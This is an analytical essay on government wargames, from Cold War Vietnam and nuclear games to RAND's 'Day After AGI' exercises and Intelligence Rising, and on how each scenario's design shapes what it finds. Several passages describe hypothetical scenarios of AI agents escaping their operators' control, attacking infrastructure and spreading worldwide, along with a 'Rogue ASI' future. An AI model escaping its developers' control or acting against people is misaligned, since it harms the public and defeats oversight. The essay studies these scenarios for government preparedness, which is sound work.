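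The first game of 1964 is a good example of the format. According to the archive's summary of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*, three teams of about 15 players met from 6 to 9 April to test proposed American strategies in an escalating war. White ruled on the results by its own judgement. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, and Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. According to the Hoover Institution, which holds material from the games, a Yellow team played China, but the Pentagon dropped it from the second game that year.

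After the 1962 game, the Red team explained that its objective "was to win even though it might take years", while Blue's seemed to be not to lose. This difference favours Red, because Blue can avoid defeat year after year without bringing the war any closer to an end. Blue has to add enough force to save the government in the South whenever it weakens, while Red has to survive, replace its losses and wait for Blue to tire. Under its objective, Blue also never reaches a point at which it has succeeded and can go home. The lesson drawn from the game was that American troops, once sent, would "be there for some time".

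In game after game, Blue bombed North Vietnam, hoping to break its morale and force it to give up. This strategy depended on the assumption that North Vietnam had a limited aim and would commit only limited resources to it. It was much less likely to work against an adversary that expected to fight for years and had already accepted heavy losses. In 1964, the game's director wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment that South Vietnam could then deliver from the air or by raids, and still keep up the pressure.

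Schneider and Ganz stress that the games kept reaching this result although the scenarios, rules and players changed. The record is impressive because the real war went the same way and proved White right about bombing. But the games were weaker evidence at the time than they seem now. White ruled on whether the bombing worked and may have doubted air power from the start, so the games alone could not have settled the argument, and Blue and White were still arguing about the bombing in 1966. LeMay thought the games were biased and complained that they gave air power too little weight. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, objected that they put human emotion ahead of rational calculations of damage.

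John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, both recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. In 1964, Ball asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, why the government was considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a recent wargame had shown that they would not work. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to the president. Sustained bombing of the North began in 1965. By the last Sigma games, in late 1967, the players were trying to settle the war rather than win it.

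### Did Proud Prophet change nuclear policy?

Proud Prophet, played in June 1983, is the Cold War game most often credited with changing policy. In the usual account, it frightened the Reagan administration into abandoning plans to fight a limited or prolonged nuclear war.

The idea came from Thomas Schelling, an economist who had run wargames at RAND. Jones (2026), writing for the US Army War College's War Room, reports that Schelling wanted to hold a superpower crisis exercise under President Kennedy, but McNamara opposed it. Schelling tried again in November 1981 at a meeting with Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense. The exercise was meant to test existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis.

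The adversary was once again the Soviet Union. A record at the Hoover Institution lists participants from the State Department, the CIA and many major military commands, as well as an officer nominated by each service chief. The designers built some of Weinberger's concerns into the scenario. According to Jones, the players followed existing doctrine and the resulting war killed 500 million people.

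At least three policy documents preceded the game. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* describes the first, guidance signed by Weinberger in March 1982 that embraced the idea of a long nuclear war. Two months later, Reagan signed a directive to develop "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict". Another directive, in January 1983, emphasised deterrence by seeking to ensure that the Soviet Union would always expect a war to turn out badly for it.

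This last document came five months before Proud Prophet, so the game cannot explain the emphasis on deterrence. The 1982 directive presented the capability to fight a long nuclear war as a way of strengthening deterrence, so officials could have talked more about deterrence after the game without changing any plans.

The claim that Proud Prophet changed policy remains unproven, though the game may well have shaken its players. Confirming it would require a later directive or war plan that dropped the 1982 requirement, and evidence that the game was the reason. A post on the political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, *nuclear war games* (2024), suggests that the earlier policy continued through the 1980s, partly because the military preferred it, but the post is commentary rather than archival research.

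### What the games had in common

No designer wrote down a list of Cold War assumptions. Six of them nevertheless recur, although most have at least one exception:

| Assumption | Typical example | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| There are two main sides | In RAND's European games, White played every country except the United States, the Soviet Union and, in the north, Norway | The first Sigma game of 1964 had a team for China |
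| The adversary is a state that everyone knows to be hostile | The Soviet Union in the European games and Proud Prophet | The Viet Cong were an insurgent movement |
| Forces can be counted | RAND gave its players data on NATO and Soviet forces | In the Sigma games, North Vietnam's endurance mattered more than its numbers |
| Attacks can be traced | Teams in the European games sent a diplomatic note with each military move | The Sigma I-64 report mentions the difficulty of establishing how far communists were involved |
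| Governments hold the decisive weapons | The mathematicians never considered an unauthorised nuclear launch | Their game did allow underground groups to sabotage armies and overthrow governments |
| Escalation goes in recognisable steps | Players in the European games could move from conventional fighting to tactical nuclear weapons and then to general war | In one round of the mathematicians' game, the superpowers began with hydrogen bombs |

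These were sensible assumptions about the Soviet Union, which was a single state with a known quarrel with the United States and central control over its nuclear weapons. The assumptions also made games easier to run, because White could brief the players from a table of forces and Blue always knew where to send a threat or an offer.

Vietnam strained the games' assumptions the most. Blue could count the enemy's troops and still misjudge the war, because the war depended on how long North Vietnam was prepared to keep fighting. The social scientists' Committee on Nature also departed from the pattern by introducing some events that no one had caused. Despite these complications, the games still depicted a contest between governments, with the Soviet Union as the threat.

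### A new exercise after the Soviet collapse

After the Cold War, the Pentagon could at first keep the crisis game format and substitute a new enemy. In July 1992, it ran a game in which Iran used a nuclear weapon first. According to the findings in the Department of Defense's *Crisis Game Nuclear Iran 16 July 1992*, the American team had no good response. A large nuclear response would look barbaric, an indecisive one would suggest that Iran's bomb had been worth having, and a conventional response would take a long time to prepare.

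RAND was working on a different format for the Air Force, which wanted to know what the spread of nuclear weapons would mean for American strategy. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe four series of exercises with 239 participants from government, Congress, the armed services, research institutes and the press. Groups of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the US president and prepared for a meeting of the National Security Council. They worked through three steps, which were out of chronological order:

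1. **The Day Of.** Something changes the nuclear situation, such as a new nuclear power threatening to use its weapons. The group writes a memo advising the president on the decisions this requires.
2. **The Day After.** Someone has used a nuclear weapon in the same crisis. The group writes a second memo.
3. **The Day Before.** The calendar goes back months or years. The group recommends policies that would make the crisis less likely or less damaging.

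The purpose of the exercise was the third step, in which participants discussed present policy. The two crises prepared them for this discussion by first letting them see what might happen if that policy failed.

RAND considered a two-sided game, with some participants playing the new nuclear power, but rejected it because separate games might have diverged too much to compare, and running them would have taken staff away from observing the players. Instead, RAND prepared the steps in advance so that every group faced the same situation. This meant that even an excellent memo in the first step could not prevent the nuclear attack in the second.

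The format suited RAND's objective of learning which policies people in Washington were likely to favour. Millot and colleagues say their sample was not random and their findings have no statistical weight. The exercises are much better evidence of opinion in Washington in the early 1990s than of how a nuclear crisis would unfold.

The four scenarios changed the threat in different ways. In the Soviet scenario, Moscow lost central control of its arsenal and several authorities held nuclear weapons, so Blue could no longer assume it was dealing with one government. In the Greater Middle East, a nuclear-armed regional power challenged American forces. In Korea, a regional enemy attacked a US ally with nuclear weapons. In South Asia, two newly nuclear states fought each other, and neither was a close American ally. Most participants did not want to intervene in the Soviet or South Asian crises,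 where they saw no immediate danger to vital American interests. In the Middle East and Korea, the dominant view was that the United States should take military action, preferably without using nuclear weapons.

Many participants also thought that a large nuclear arsenal no longer made the United States safer overall. They wanted conventional weapons that could limit the damage from a small enemy arsenal, and forces that could fight from beyond the range of enemy missiles. Millot and colleagues concluded that air power was "uniquely suited" to these missions. That conclusion follows reasonably well from what participants wanted, but it also suited the Air Force, which had commissioned the study, and the exercise, which had no opposing team, did not test it.

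### From nuclear weapons to cyberspace

RAND used the format again in 1995, after the Defense Department had set up a board on information warfare. Molander, Riddile and Wilson ran evolving versions of the game over about five months, as they describe in *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996). The more than 170 participants included senior officers and officials. For the first time in the main series, they also included executives from the telecommunications and computer industries, which owned most of the networks under discussion.

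The three steps and the memos to the president stayed the same. In the first step, an adversary threatened to use cyberattacks, whereas in the nuclear series it had threatened to use a bomb. In the second, it carried out large-scale cyberattacks. In the third, players considered what the government should do now. Molander and colleagues wrote the scenario by gradually increasing the cyberattacks and reducing the conventional fighting.

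They had considered four scenarios:

- Iran tries to dominate the Persian Gulf with the help of a movement inside Saudi Arabia.
- China attacks Taiwan after it declares independence.
- A Russian crime organisation tries to send nuclear material to Iran.
- Revolutionaries in Mexico use information campaigns to keep the United States from helping the government.

In the final choice between Iran and China, RAND chose Iran. Senior participants already knew the Gulf, RAND had a tested exercise set there, and a conflict with China would have introduced the danger of nuclear war from the start. These were good practical reasons, but the choice preserved the old assumption that the main adversary would be a state Americans already regarded as hostile. One of the study's main conclusions was that small groups and even individuals might be able to attack important networks, because the skills were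 cheap to acquire. Yet the two scenarios built around criminals and revolutionaries had dropped out before the final comparison.

The exercise broke more sharply with the Cold War in other respects. Participants soon had to consider the United States itself as well as the Gulf, and they debated whether to close the banks, ration electricity and restrict air traffic. Molander and colleagues warned that the government might not know that an attack had begun, who was behind it or how it worked, and that an accident or a thrill-seeking hacker could look much the same. However, the players had an obvious suspect because they were in the middle of a confrontation with Iran. The same failures would have been harder to interpret outside a crisis.

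The Defense Department, the game's sponsor, also asked RAND to concentrate on defence and avoid the subject of American cyberattacks as far as possible. Molander and colleagues compared this to asking people to discuss missile defences without mentioning American missiles. Participants kept returning to the subject anyway. The first two steps of the game allowed for offensive options, but the recommendations covered only defence.

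Molander and colleagues concluded that key assumptions of American military strategy were out of date because distance no longer protected the country. They recommended that the White House put someone in charge and begin by assessing the risk. The assessment was necessary because RAND had written the vulnerabilities into the scenario, so the exercise could not show that they were real.

Participants never agreed on how serious the danger was. One group thought that companies had good reasons of their own to secure their networks and that heavy government action might do harm. More participants agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that the government could shut one down during a crisis.

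Molander and colleagues reported in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* that participants tended to take the threat more seriously the more they learned and argued about it. They may have been learning about a real danger, but they were also spending half a day in a crisis for which RAND said it had deliberately collected threats from the high end of the range. Without a comparison group, an exercise cannot separate the effect of learning about the danger from the effect of the scenario. The same problem arises now that RAND uses the format for AI crises.

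## How are AI-crisis exercises for officials built, and what have they found?

RAND uses a shortened version of its Day After exercise, first developed for nuclear crises, to study how governments might respond to advanced AI. It calls the new series "Day After AGI" and runs it on its Infinite Potential platform. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

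Players facing very different threats have similarly asked for a government that can judge an AI system without relying on the company that built it. Many of the other findings depend heavily on what RAND told the players and what it withheld.

### How a session works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours and need no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a cabinet-level group that advises the president, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting. Players represent their departments' interests but do not have to imitate the people who run them.

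A session has two turns:

1. An expert briefs the group on a crisis, using intelligence reports and public information, and answers questions. The players discuss what they want to achieve, consider options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president.
2. The crisis takes a new direction, usually for the worse. After another briefing, the players advise the president again. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their first recommendations.

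RAND writes both turns in advance, so players can change their advice but not the course of the crisis.

RAND's nuclear exercises ended with participants discussing what the government should have done beforehand. Only some of the AI-crisis sessions include this step, so much of the advice about preparing for a crisis comes from RAND's analysts, who infer what would have helped from what the players lacked.

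RAND set the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future because AI is improving quickly and it wanted to explore what could happen soon. Yet it tells players to assume that computer systems are about as vulnerable as they are today, and that technology and world politics are much the same except where the scenario specifies a change.

These instructions save time because players don't have to learn about an invented world, but they may also favour the attacker. A scenario can introduce a far better AI system while hospitals and power companies keep the defences they had on the day of the session. Real defenders would have had the same 12 to 18 months to prepare, perhaps with some of the same AI tools. When players conclude that the country's defences are too weak, they are partly repeating what RAND told them to assume.

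### Why RAND chose this design

RAND expects US government policy on AGI to develop through crises and incidents rather than mainly in advance, because the effects of AGI could be very large but nobody knows what form they will take. A government can still make contingency plans for such crises, and the exercises are meant to identify which plans and tools it would need. Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

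The short format lets RAND repeat an exercise with many different groups. RAND wanted a wide range of participants because AGI might affect almost any part of government, and people with different experience might notice different problems. But each player gets little time to speak, because two hours shared among sixteen players is seven and a half minutes each, before subtracting time for briefings.

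RAND started the work itself and pays for it from its income and from gifts. Smith and colleagues list donors including Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all known for funding work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Because no outside client commissioned the work, no ministry can insist on its preferred adversary, which is a problem in commissioned games, but no client has to agree that RAND has chosen the right threats either.

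### From a discussion to a finding

RAND designed the series to answer three questions:

- What issues were players trying to make sense of, and what information did they look for?
- What capabilities did they wish they had?
- What playbooks, or prepared plans for responding, did they think someone needed to write and test?

A notetaker records what players say about each question and any needs they imply. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then review the notes from several runs. They identify the judgements that the players' advice depended on and list the capabilities and playbooks that might have helped. If players argued about who had launched an attack, for example, the analysts infer that the government needs a faster way to find out.

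RAND has since made this process more standardised. For RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), notetakers used a standard template in 26 games. An internal AI tool combined their notes, and RAND reviewed the results for accuracy and completeness.

The method produces good lists of things a government might want, but it is less useful for deciding which to buy, because players do not have to give up one capability to get another. Asking people what they wish they had also encourages them to think of something. A long list of gaps is therefore weak evidence that a government is badly prepared, although a particular gap may be real and easy to check.

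### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026, even nearer than the series' usual 12 to 18 months ahead.

The first turn opens after the cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. An intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The government does not know who is responsible. It is considering both military options against the suspected states and shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. The players therefore had reason to suspect AI from the beginning.

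In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have spread worldwide. The agents do not communicate, so players have to guess the agents' goals.

All four groups spent time in the first turn discussing who was to blame, because the responses they favoured for different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and move quickly to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If the culprit was a rogue AI agent, they would want China's help, and perhaps also if it was terrorists, as part of a broad coalition. That help would be hard to get if the president had already sent forces to the Taiwan Strait.

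Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive action. This makes the problem of attribution harder, because a government may suffer another attack if it waits for proof but may alienate the country whose help it needs if it acts early.

In the second turn, the groups struggled to decide how to fight the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to shut down dangerous machines but doubted the government could do it. The government would need to know which machines were in use and to work with the companies that made and operated them, some abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, in case the agents had already taken over the software. In two sessions that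 looked back at what the government could have done earlier, participants worried about what such switches would mean for security and civil rights.

Other concerns came up less often. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks the government would need for its response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

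The four sessions had 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials. Eleven of those officials were in the fourth session, which had no analysts. In the third session, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts, and only one had worked in government. So when Smith and colleagues write that participants in all the exercises wanted something, they are often describing what policy analysts think officials would need. The fourth session is the best evidence of what officials themselves want, but it is only one session.

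RAND first looked for officials whose current or most recent office dealt substantially with AI policy. It then added people from other national security agencies, people recommended by invitees or its own experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. It deliberately mixed technical experts with non-technical people. Even so, most of those invited probably knew more about AI than the average cabinet member, and a real committee might take longer to consider that an AI agent could be acting on its own.

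Smith and colleagues give two reasons for choosing this threat. People often describe AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control as serious dangers to national security, and a rogue AI would, at least initially, have to act through computer networks, so one scenario could cover both. They emphasised loss of control because the harm could be very large, while acknowledging that it is unclear how it would happen. The potential harm is a good reason to think about loss of control, but it does not make this particular scenario likely.

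RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. It may make larger changes in future, such as letting players identify an attacker quickly or giving the country better-protected infrastructure. RAND could then see whether these changes help players, which would be more informative than hearing another group ask for them.

### Other crises in the series

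Robot Insurgency begins with an attack by an unknown culprit, whereas in Two Moonshots the rival is known and there has been no attack. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report six runs of Two Moonshots in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and it asks for direct government support.

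Players had to judge whether these claims were believable and whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Players more worried about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American companies, for example by relaxing energy regulations or giving them access to classified data. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

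The players had the same briefing, so their different recommendations must have come largely from the beliefs they brought with them. The game could not show whose beliefs were right, because it ended before anyone found out what AGI would do.

The Cyber Surprise scenario combines a rival's AI breakthrough with cyberattacks. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, summarises RAND's report on six sessions in 2025. In the scenario, China has built an AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. As it comes into use, American intelligence agencies start losing their secret access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies, and others hit Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing but is inconclusive, and the attacker could also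 be an AI system that has escaped its operators' control or a third party exploiting the confusion.

Many players were ready to escalate. They proposed sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". That pressure came partly from the scenario, in which they started with an advantage and then began to lose it. The players knew that retaliation was possible, but they never had to deal with it because nobody was playing China.

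*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, who face an accidental pandemic from an AI-generated virus and a race among states and other groups to acquire similar weapons. The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI merely made existing biological threats worse or changed them fundamentally, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Unlike many of the other capabilities that players in the series requested, early warning would help whether a dangerous virus came from an accident, an attack or nature.

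China is the adversary again in Societal Warfare, a game RAND ran seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a scenario in which China exploits Americans' anger about job losses and fears about AI safety, and later escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to separate genuine protest from foreign interference in time to respond. They also saw that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without good communication with federal agencies.

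RAND has also combined observations from 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, in a report on loss of control. The five scenarios in these games were Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula.

The report covers more than runaway machines. RAND asked what people would need if technical control, economic stability and social legitimacy might all collapse.

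RAND's report on economic and social effects also covers 26 games, which used the Economic Crisis and the Business and Civil Society scenarios. The central problems in these games do not require an attacker. Players feared that AI would eliminate jobs faster than retraining programmes could respond, and that income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support. They also worried that adopting AI faster to keep pace with China could cause more unrest at home.

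Adding up the totals in these reports would count some games twice, because Business and Civil Society appears in both collections of 26 games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*, which covers 17 games, may also include some of the same sessions.

### A version for European governments

The exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France use RAND's format but change the adversary and the kind of political problem. Shamir and colleagues developed them through a programme run by RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each country held one session, in which 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. The three sessions included at least 45 officials, compared with 17 in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, so they are better evidence of what people in government think.

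The officials know that criminals are using an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. But their own government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a business they had treated as a national asset. They also depend on the company's own account of how dangerous the model is.

In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. The model is open-weight, so people can download it and run it on their own computers. The government loses the leverage it had in the first turn because criminals who lose access to FlowGPT can switch to the competitor's model.

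The officials spent much of their time discussing whether they faced a national crisis or an unusually bad period of cybercrime. Shamir and colleagues conclude that governments should agree in advance on what would turn an AI incident into a national crisis. Officials also lacked a basic assessment of which systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. They debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with potential adversaries. They found specific advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than a general public warning or silence.

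Shamir and colleagues do not list attribution to a state or a rogue AI among the main issues they report, although it dominated the first turn of Robot Insurgency. European officials may care about attribution just as much as Americans do, but they already knew from the scenario that criminals were responsible.

### Canada starts with the technology

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives. They received a background paper beforehand and discussed the possible state of AI in 2030, rather than one unfolding crisis.

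Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how the organisers constructed these futures. They considered five rates of progress in AI, two levels of human control and three possibilities for how many companies or countries lead the field. This gives 30 combinations, from which they chose five scenarios:

- **AI Stall:** AI is about as capable as in 2025 but easier to control. The main danger is that criminals or terrorists misuse it.
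- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is much more capable, and individual users can mostly control it. People gradually lose their role in making decisions as everyone hands more work to AI.
- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more rivals control superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The danger is an extremely fast, AI-driven war.
- **Hyperpower:** A single company or country controls superintelligent AI and could use it to dominate the world.
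- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody can control one or more superintelligent systems, which threaten humanity's survival.

The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because these are harder to deal with and governments usually neglect them. They left out a scenario in which AI stays at roughly human level because they expected this stage to be brief. They thought it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligent system, especially one developed soon, but two of the five scenarios assume that people can because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

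This method can include dangers that would never cause an emergency meeting. In Precarious Precipice, for example, there may be no particular day on which people lose control, so a cabinet would have nothing to respond to. But participants do not have to decide anything under pressure, so the workshop provides little evidence about how a government would behave in a crisis.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota report as their overarching finding that governments need to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. But three of the five scenarios assumed superintelligence by 2030, so the workshop was bound to discuss preparing for it. They give stronger support in an argument that does not depend on the workshop, which is that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would be too serious for a government to ignore. The workshop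 discussions do not settle whether the chance is that high or whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Which threats each exercise presupposes

| Exercise | Sessions | What the scenario presupposes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A deadly cyberattack, later traced to uncontrolled AI agents | Who is responsible in the first turn; what the agents want |
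| Two Moonshots | 6 | China as a rival in a race to AGI, with no attack | Whether the claims about AGI are true; how long a lead would last |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese AI system that shuts American spies out of Chinese networks | Whether China, an uncontrolled AI or a third party is behind the cyberattacks |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An accidental pandemic, then a race for similar weapons | How much AI adds to the threat; when to retaliate or escalate |
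| Societal Warfare | 7 | A Chinese influence campaign that leads to physical attacks | How to separate foreign interference from genuine protest |
| RAND's loss-of-control report | 26 | Advances in AGI that outpace governance | Varies between the five scenarios |
| RAND's economic and social report | 26 | Rapid economic disruption from AI | How to support people who lose work; how to deal with very powerful companies |
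| German, Dutch and French exercises | 3 | Criminals misusing a state-backed AI model, then an open-weight rival | When the attacks become a national crisis; how dangerous the model is |
| Canadian workshop | 1 | How capable and controllable AI is in 2030, and how many actors lead | Who those actors are; what event might start a crisis |

China is the named rival in Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare, and a leading suspect in Robot Insurgency. RAND's designers chose China for these roles. Players could disagree about how to respond but could not choose a different rival, so China's frequent appearance is not evidence that experts see it as the main source of AI crises.

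### What the players found and what RAND told them

In several exercises, players most wanted the information that the organisers had withheld. Robot Insurgency withheld the culprit's identity, and players asked for better attribution. Players in Two Moonshots knew who their rival was but could not verify the technical claims, so they asked for ways to check them. The European officials knew who the culprit was but had no agreed definition of a crisis, and they asked for one.

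These needs may still be real, since a government could easily face a cyberattack without knowing who launched it. But an exercise that withholds the attacker's identity cannot show how often this would happen, or whether better attribution deserves more money than, say, backup generators for hospitals.

Some conclusions come even more directly from the scenario. Participants in Robot Insurgency said an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far, but RAND had decided how far they would spread. RAND had also decided that investigators would identify the cause within a week, which could be much too optimistic. Participants in all four groups thought cooperation with China would be vital, but nobody played China, so it couldn't refuse.

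RAND's report on Societal Warfare says players "found" that hostile messages succeed because their targets already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. The exercise could not test this, because RAND had written the campaign in advance and there were no members of the public to persuade. The claim may still be true, and research on public opinion could test it.

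The players' own contribution is clearest where they disagreed after hearing the same briefing, or noticed a practical problem that the options did not mention. For example, players argued over whether civilians should destroy dangerous robots, and one group realised it might have no safe way to communicate. A single session is enough to raise a problem like this, and officials can then check whether an emergency communications system exists, but four to ten sessions are far too few to establish how often a real government would choose to escalate.

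The need for independent technical knowledge has stronger support because it appears under such different threats:

- Players in Robot Insurgency wanted the government to be able to analyse a rogue AI quickly.
- In Two Moonshots, they wanted to check claims about AGI from China and from an American company.
- Players in Cyber Surprise had no reliable information about what the Chinese system could do or how it compared with American ones.
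- European officials did not want to rely on the developer's assessment of its own model.
- RAND's report on the economic games recommends that governments evaluate advanced AI systems themselves instead of trusting the companies' reports.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if unrelated organisations had reached it separately, because RAND was involved in all five sets of exercises and asks its players what they lack. Players also get only a short briefing on any AI system, so they would naturally ask for more. Still, the need exists whether the adversary is a state, a criminal gang or a rogue AI, and a government can check today whether it has people who could evaluate a powerful model within days.

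Such a check might begin with the AI companies. Many participants in Robot Insurgency observed that most AI experts work in the private sector, and that the government might need to partner with AI developers even to analyse a rogue system. In May 2026, RAND and Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California, brought together officials from six federal agencies and leaders of several AI companies for a gathering that included a "cyber surprise" exercise.

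An opponent who reacts would test other parts of the players' advice, especially their readiness to sabotage a rival. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a tabletop exercise in July 2026 in which members of two US House of Representatives committees faced an AI agent playing Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent could make its own moves, but CSIS, like RAND in three of its scenarios, had decided beforehand that the adversary would be China.

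## What changes when AI developers take part or run their own exercises?

In most of RAND's exercises for officials, nobody plays the AI developer. Players can ask a developer for help, but it cannot refuse, stall or ask for something in return. When people do play the developer, the government has to handle the developer's interests while it deals with the threat.

Suppose card payments fail across a country and ministers suspect an AI agent. If the game treats the developer as a resource, ministers ask its engineers for help and White makes up the answers. If the developer has players of its own, they can weigh the request against their customers, their legal liability and their lead over competitors. The developer may also be the source of the crisis, if the agent escaped from its computers. Its staff then know more about the agent than anyone else but also have the strongest reason to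 play the problem down.

RAND has used the first and last of these positions. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted partnerships with AI companies. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, criminals used a company's model for their attacks. In both cases the organisers decided how the company behaved.

### How Intelligence Rising works

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI, developers have their own teams. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces the game to July 2017, when researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried out an exercise with no fixed rules. In 2019 a five-day design workshop in Oxford turned it into a tabletop game with rules, and an online version followed in 2020.

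There are usually four teams of two or three people. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, such as recruiting researchers or blockading Taiwan, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret.
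3. The facilitator works out the results of all the moves at once. Scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power help to settle what succeeds, often with a roll of the dice.

A government can take only two actions, so it cannot attend to everything. A "technology tree" sets out which AI advances depend on which others. Its fourth and last level contains what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, another dice roll decides whether it is safe.

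The rules made the games easier to compare, but facilitators still relied heavily on their own judgement. They differed, for instance, over how to resolve an attempt to nationalise a company and how to decide whether an advanced AI system was safe.

In the early free-form games, the designers also tried adding other teams. Those that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it had few moves and made little difference, so the designers limited the teams to states and developers. That choice is reasonable for a game about a long race but would suit a sudden crisis less well, because banks, hospitals and courts could affect how a government copes with a week of failed payments.

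### What the facilitators concluded

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Companies nearly always ended up racing each other when their research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important AI safety was, but often neglected it in their own research until the last moment. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones did. Players on the Chinese government and company teams tended to sit and plan together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams.

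In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind used cyber or military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. Agreements to slow down were rare, and usually at least one team broke them. Games went better when states cooperated early or paused development before anyone had reached the final level.

In almost every game, the facilitator asked the developer team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay for safety. No team ever did, although many of the players knew a lot about AI risk. Players made this choice themselves, so it is better evidence than an outcome the designers wrote in advance. But teams often faced the choice on the last turn, when they had nothing to gain by waiting, whereas a real company could wait a year and still release its product.

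Other results depend more on the game's design. Governments were slow and reactive, but the designers had built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted first. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it would comply or try to cheat, which may have suggested cheating to players who had not considered it. Players acting as the Chinese government took AI safety at least as seriously as those acting as the American government. But this is weak evidence about the real Chinese government, because most of the games took place in Britain and the United States and many players were less comfortable portraying China.

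AI companies arranged four of the 43 games. The findings combine these with games for students, insurers, think tanks and others, so they do not show whether people who build AI play the role of a developer differently from people who don't. The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the paper, and they acknowledge that this could have biased their conclusions. They had post-game forms for only 17 games and relied on memory and some client reports for the rest.

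### Which technology assumptions are out of date

The designers settled the technology in 2019 and 2020, and some of it is now history:

- **Who leads:** They expected large, established firms to dominate, with start-ups appearing only as occasional shocks. By 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged that start-ups were producing the best AI products. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) gives OpenAI and DeepSeek as typical company teams.
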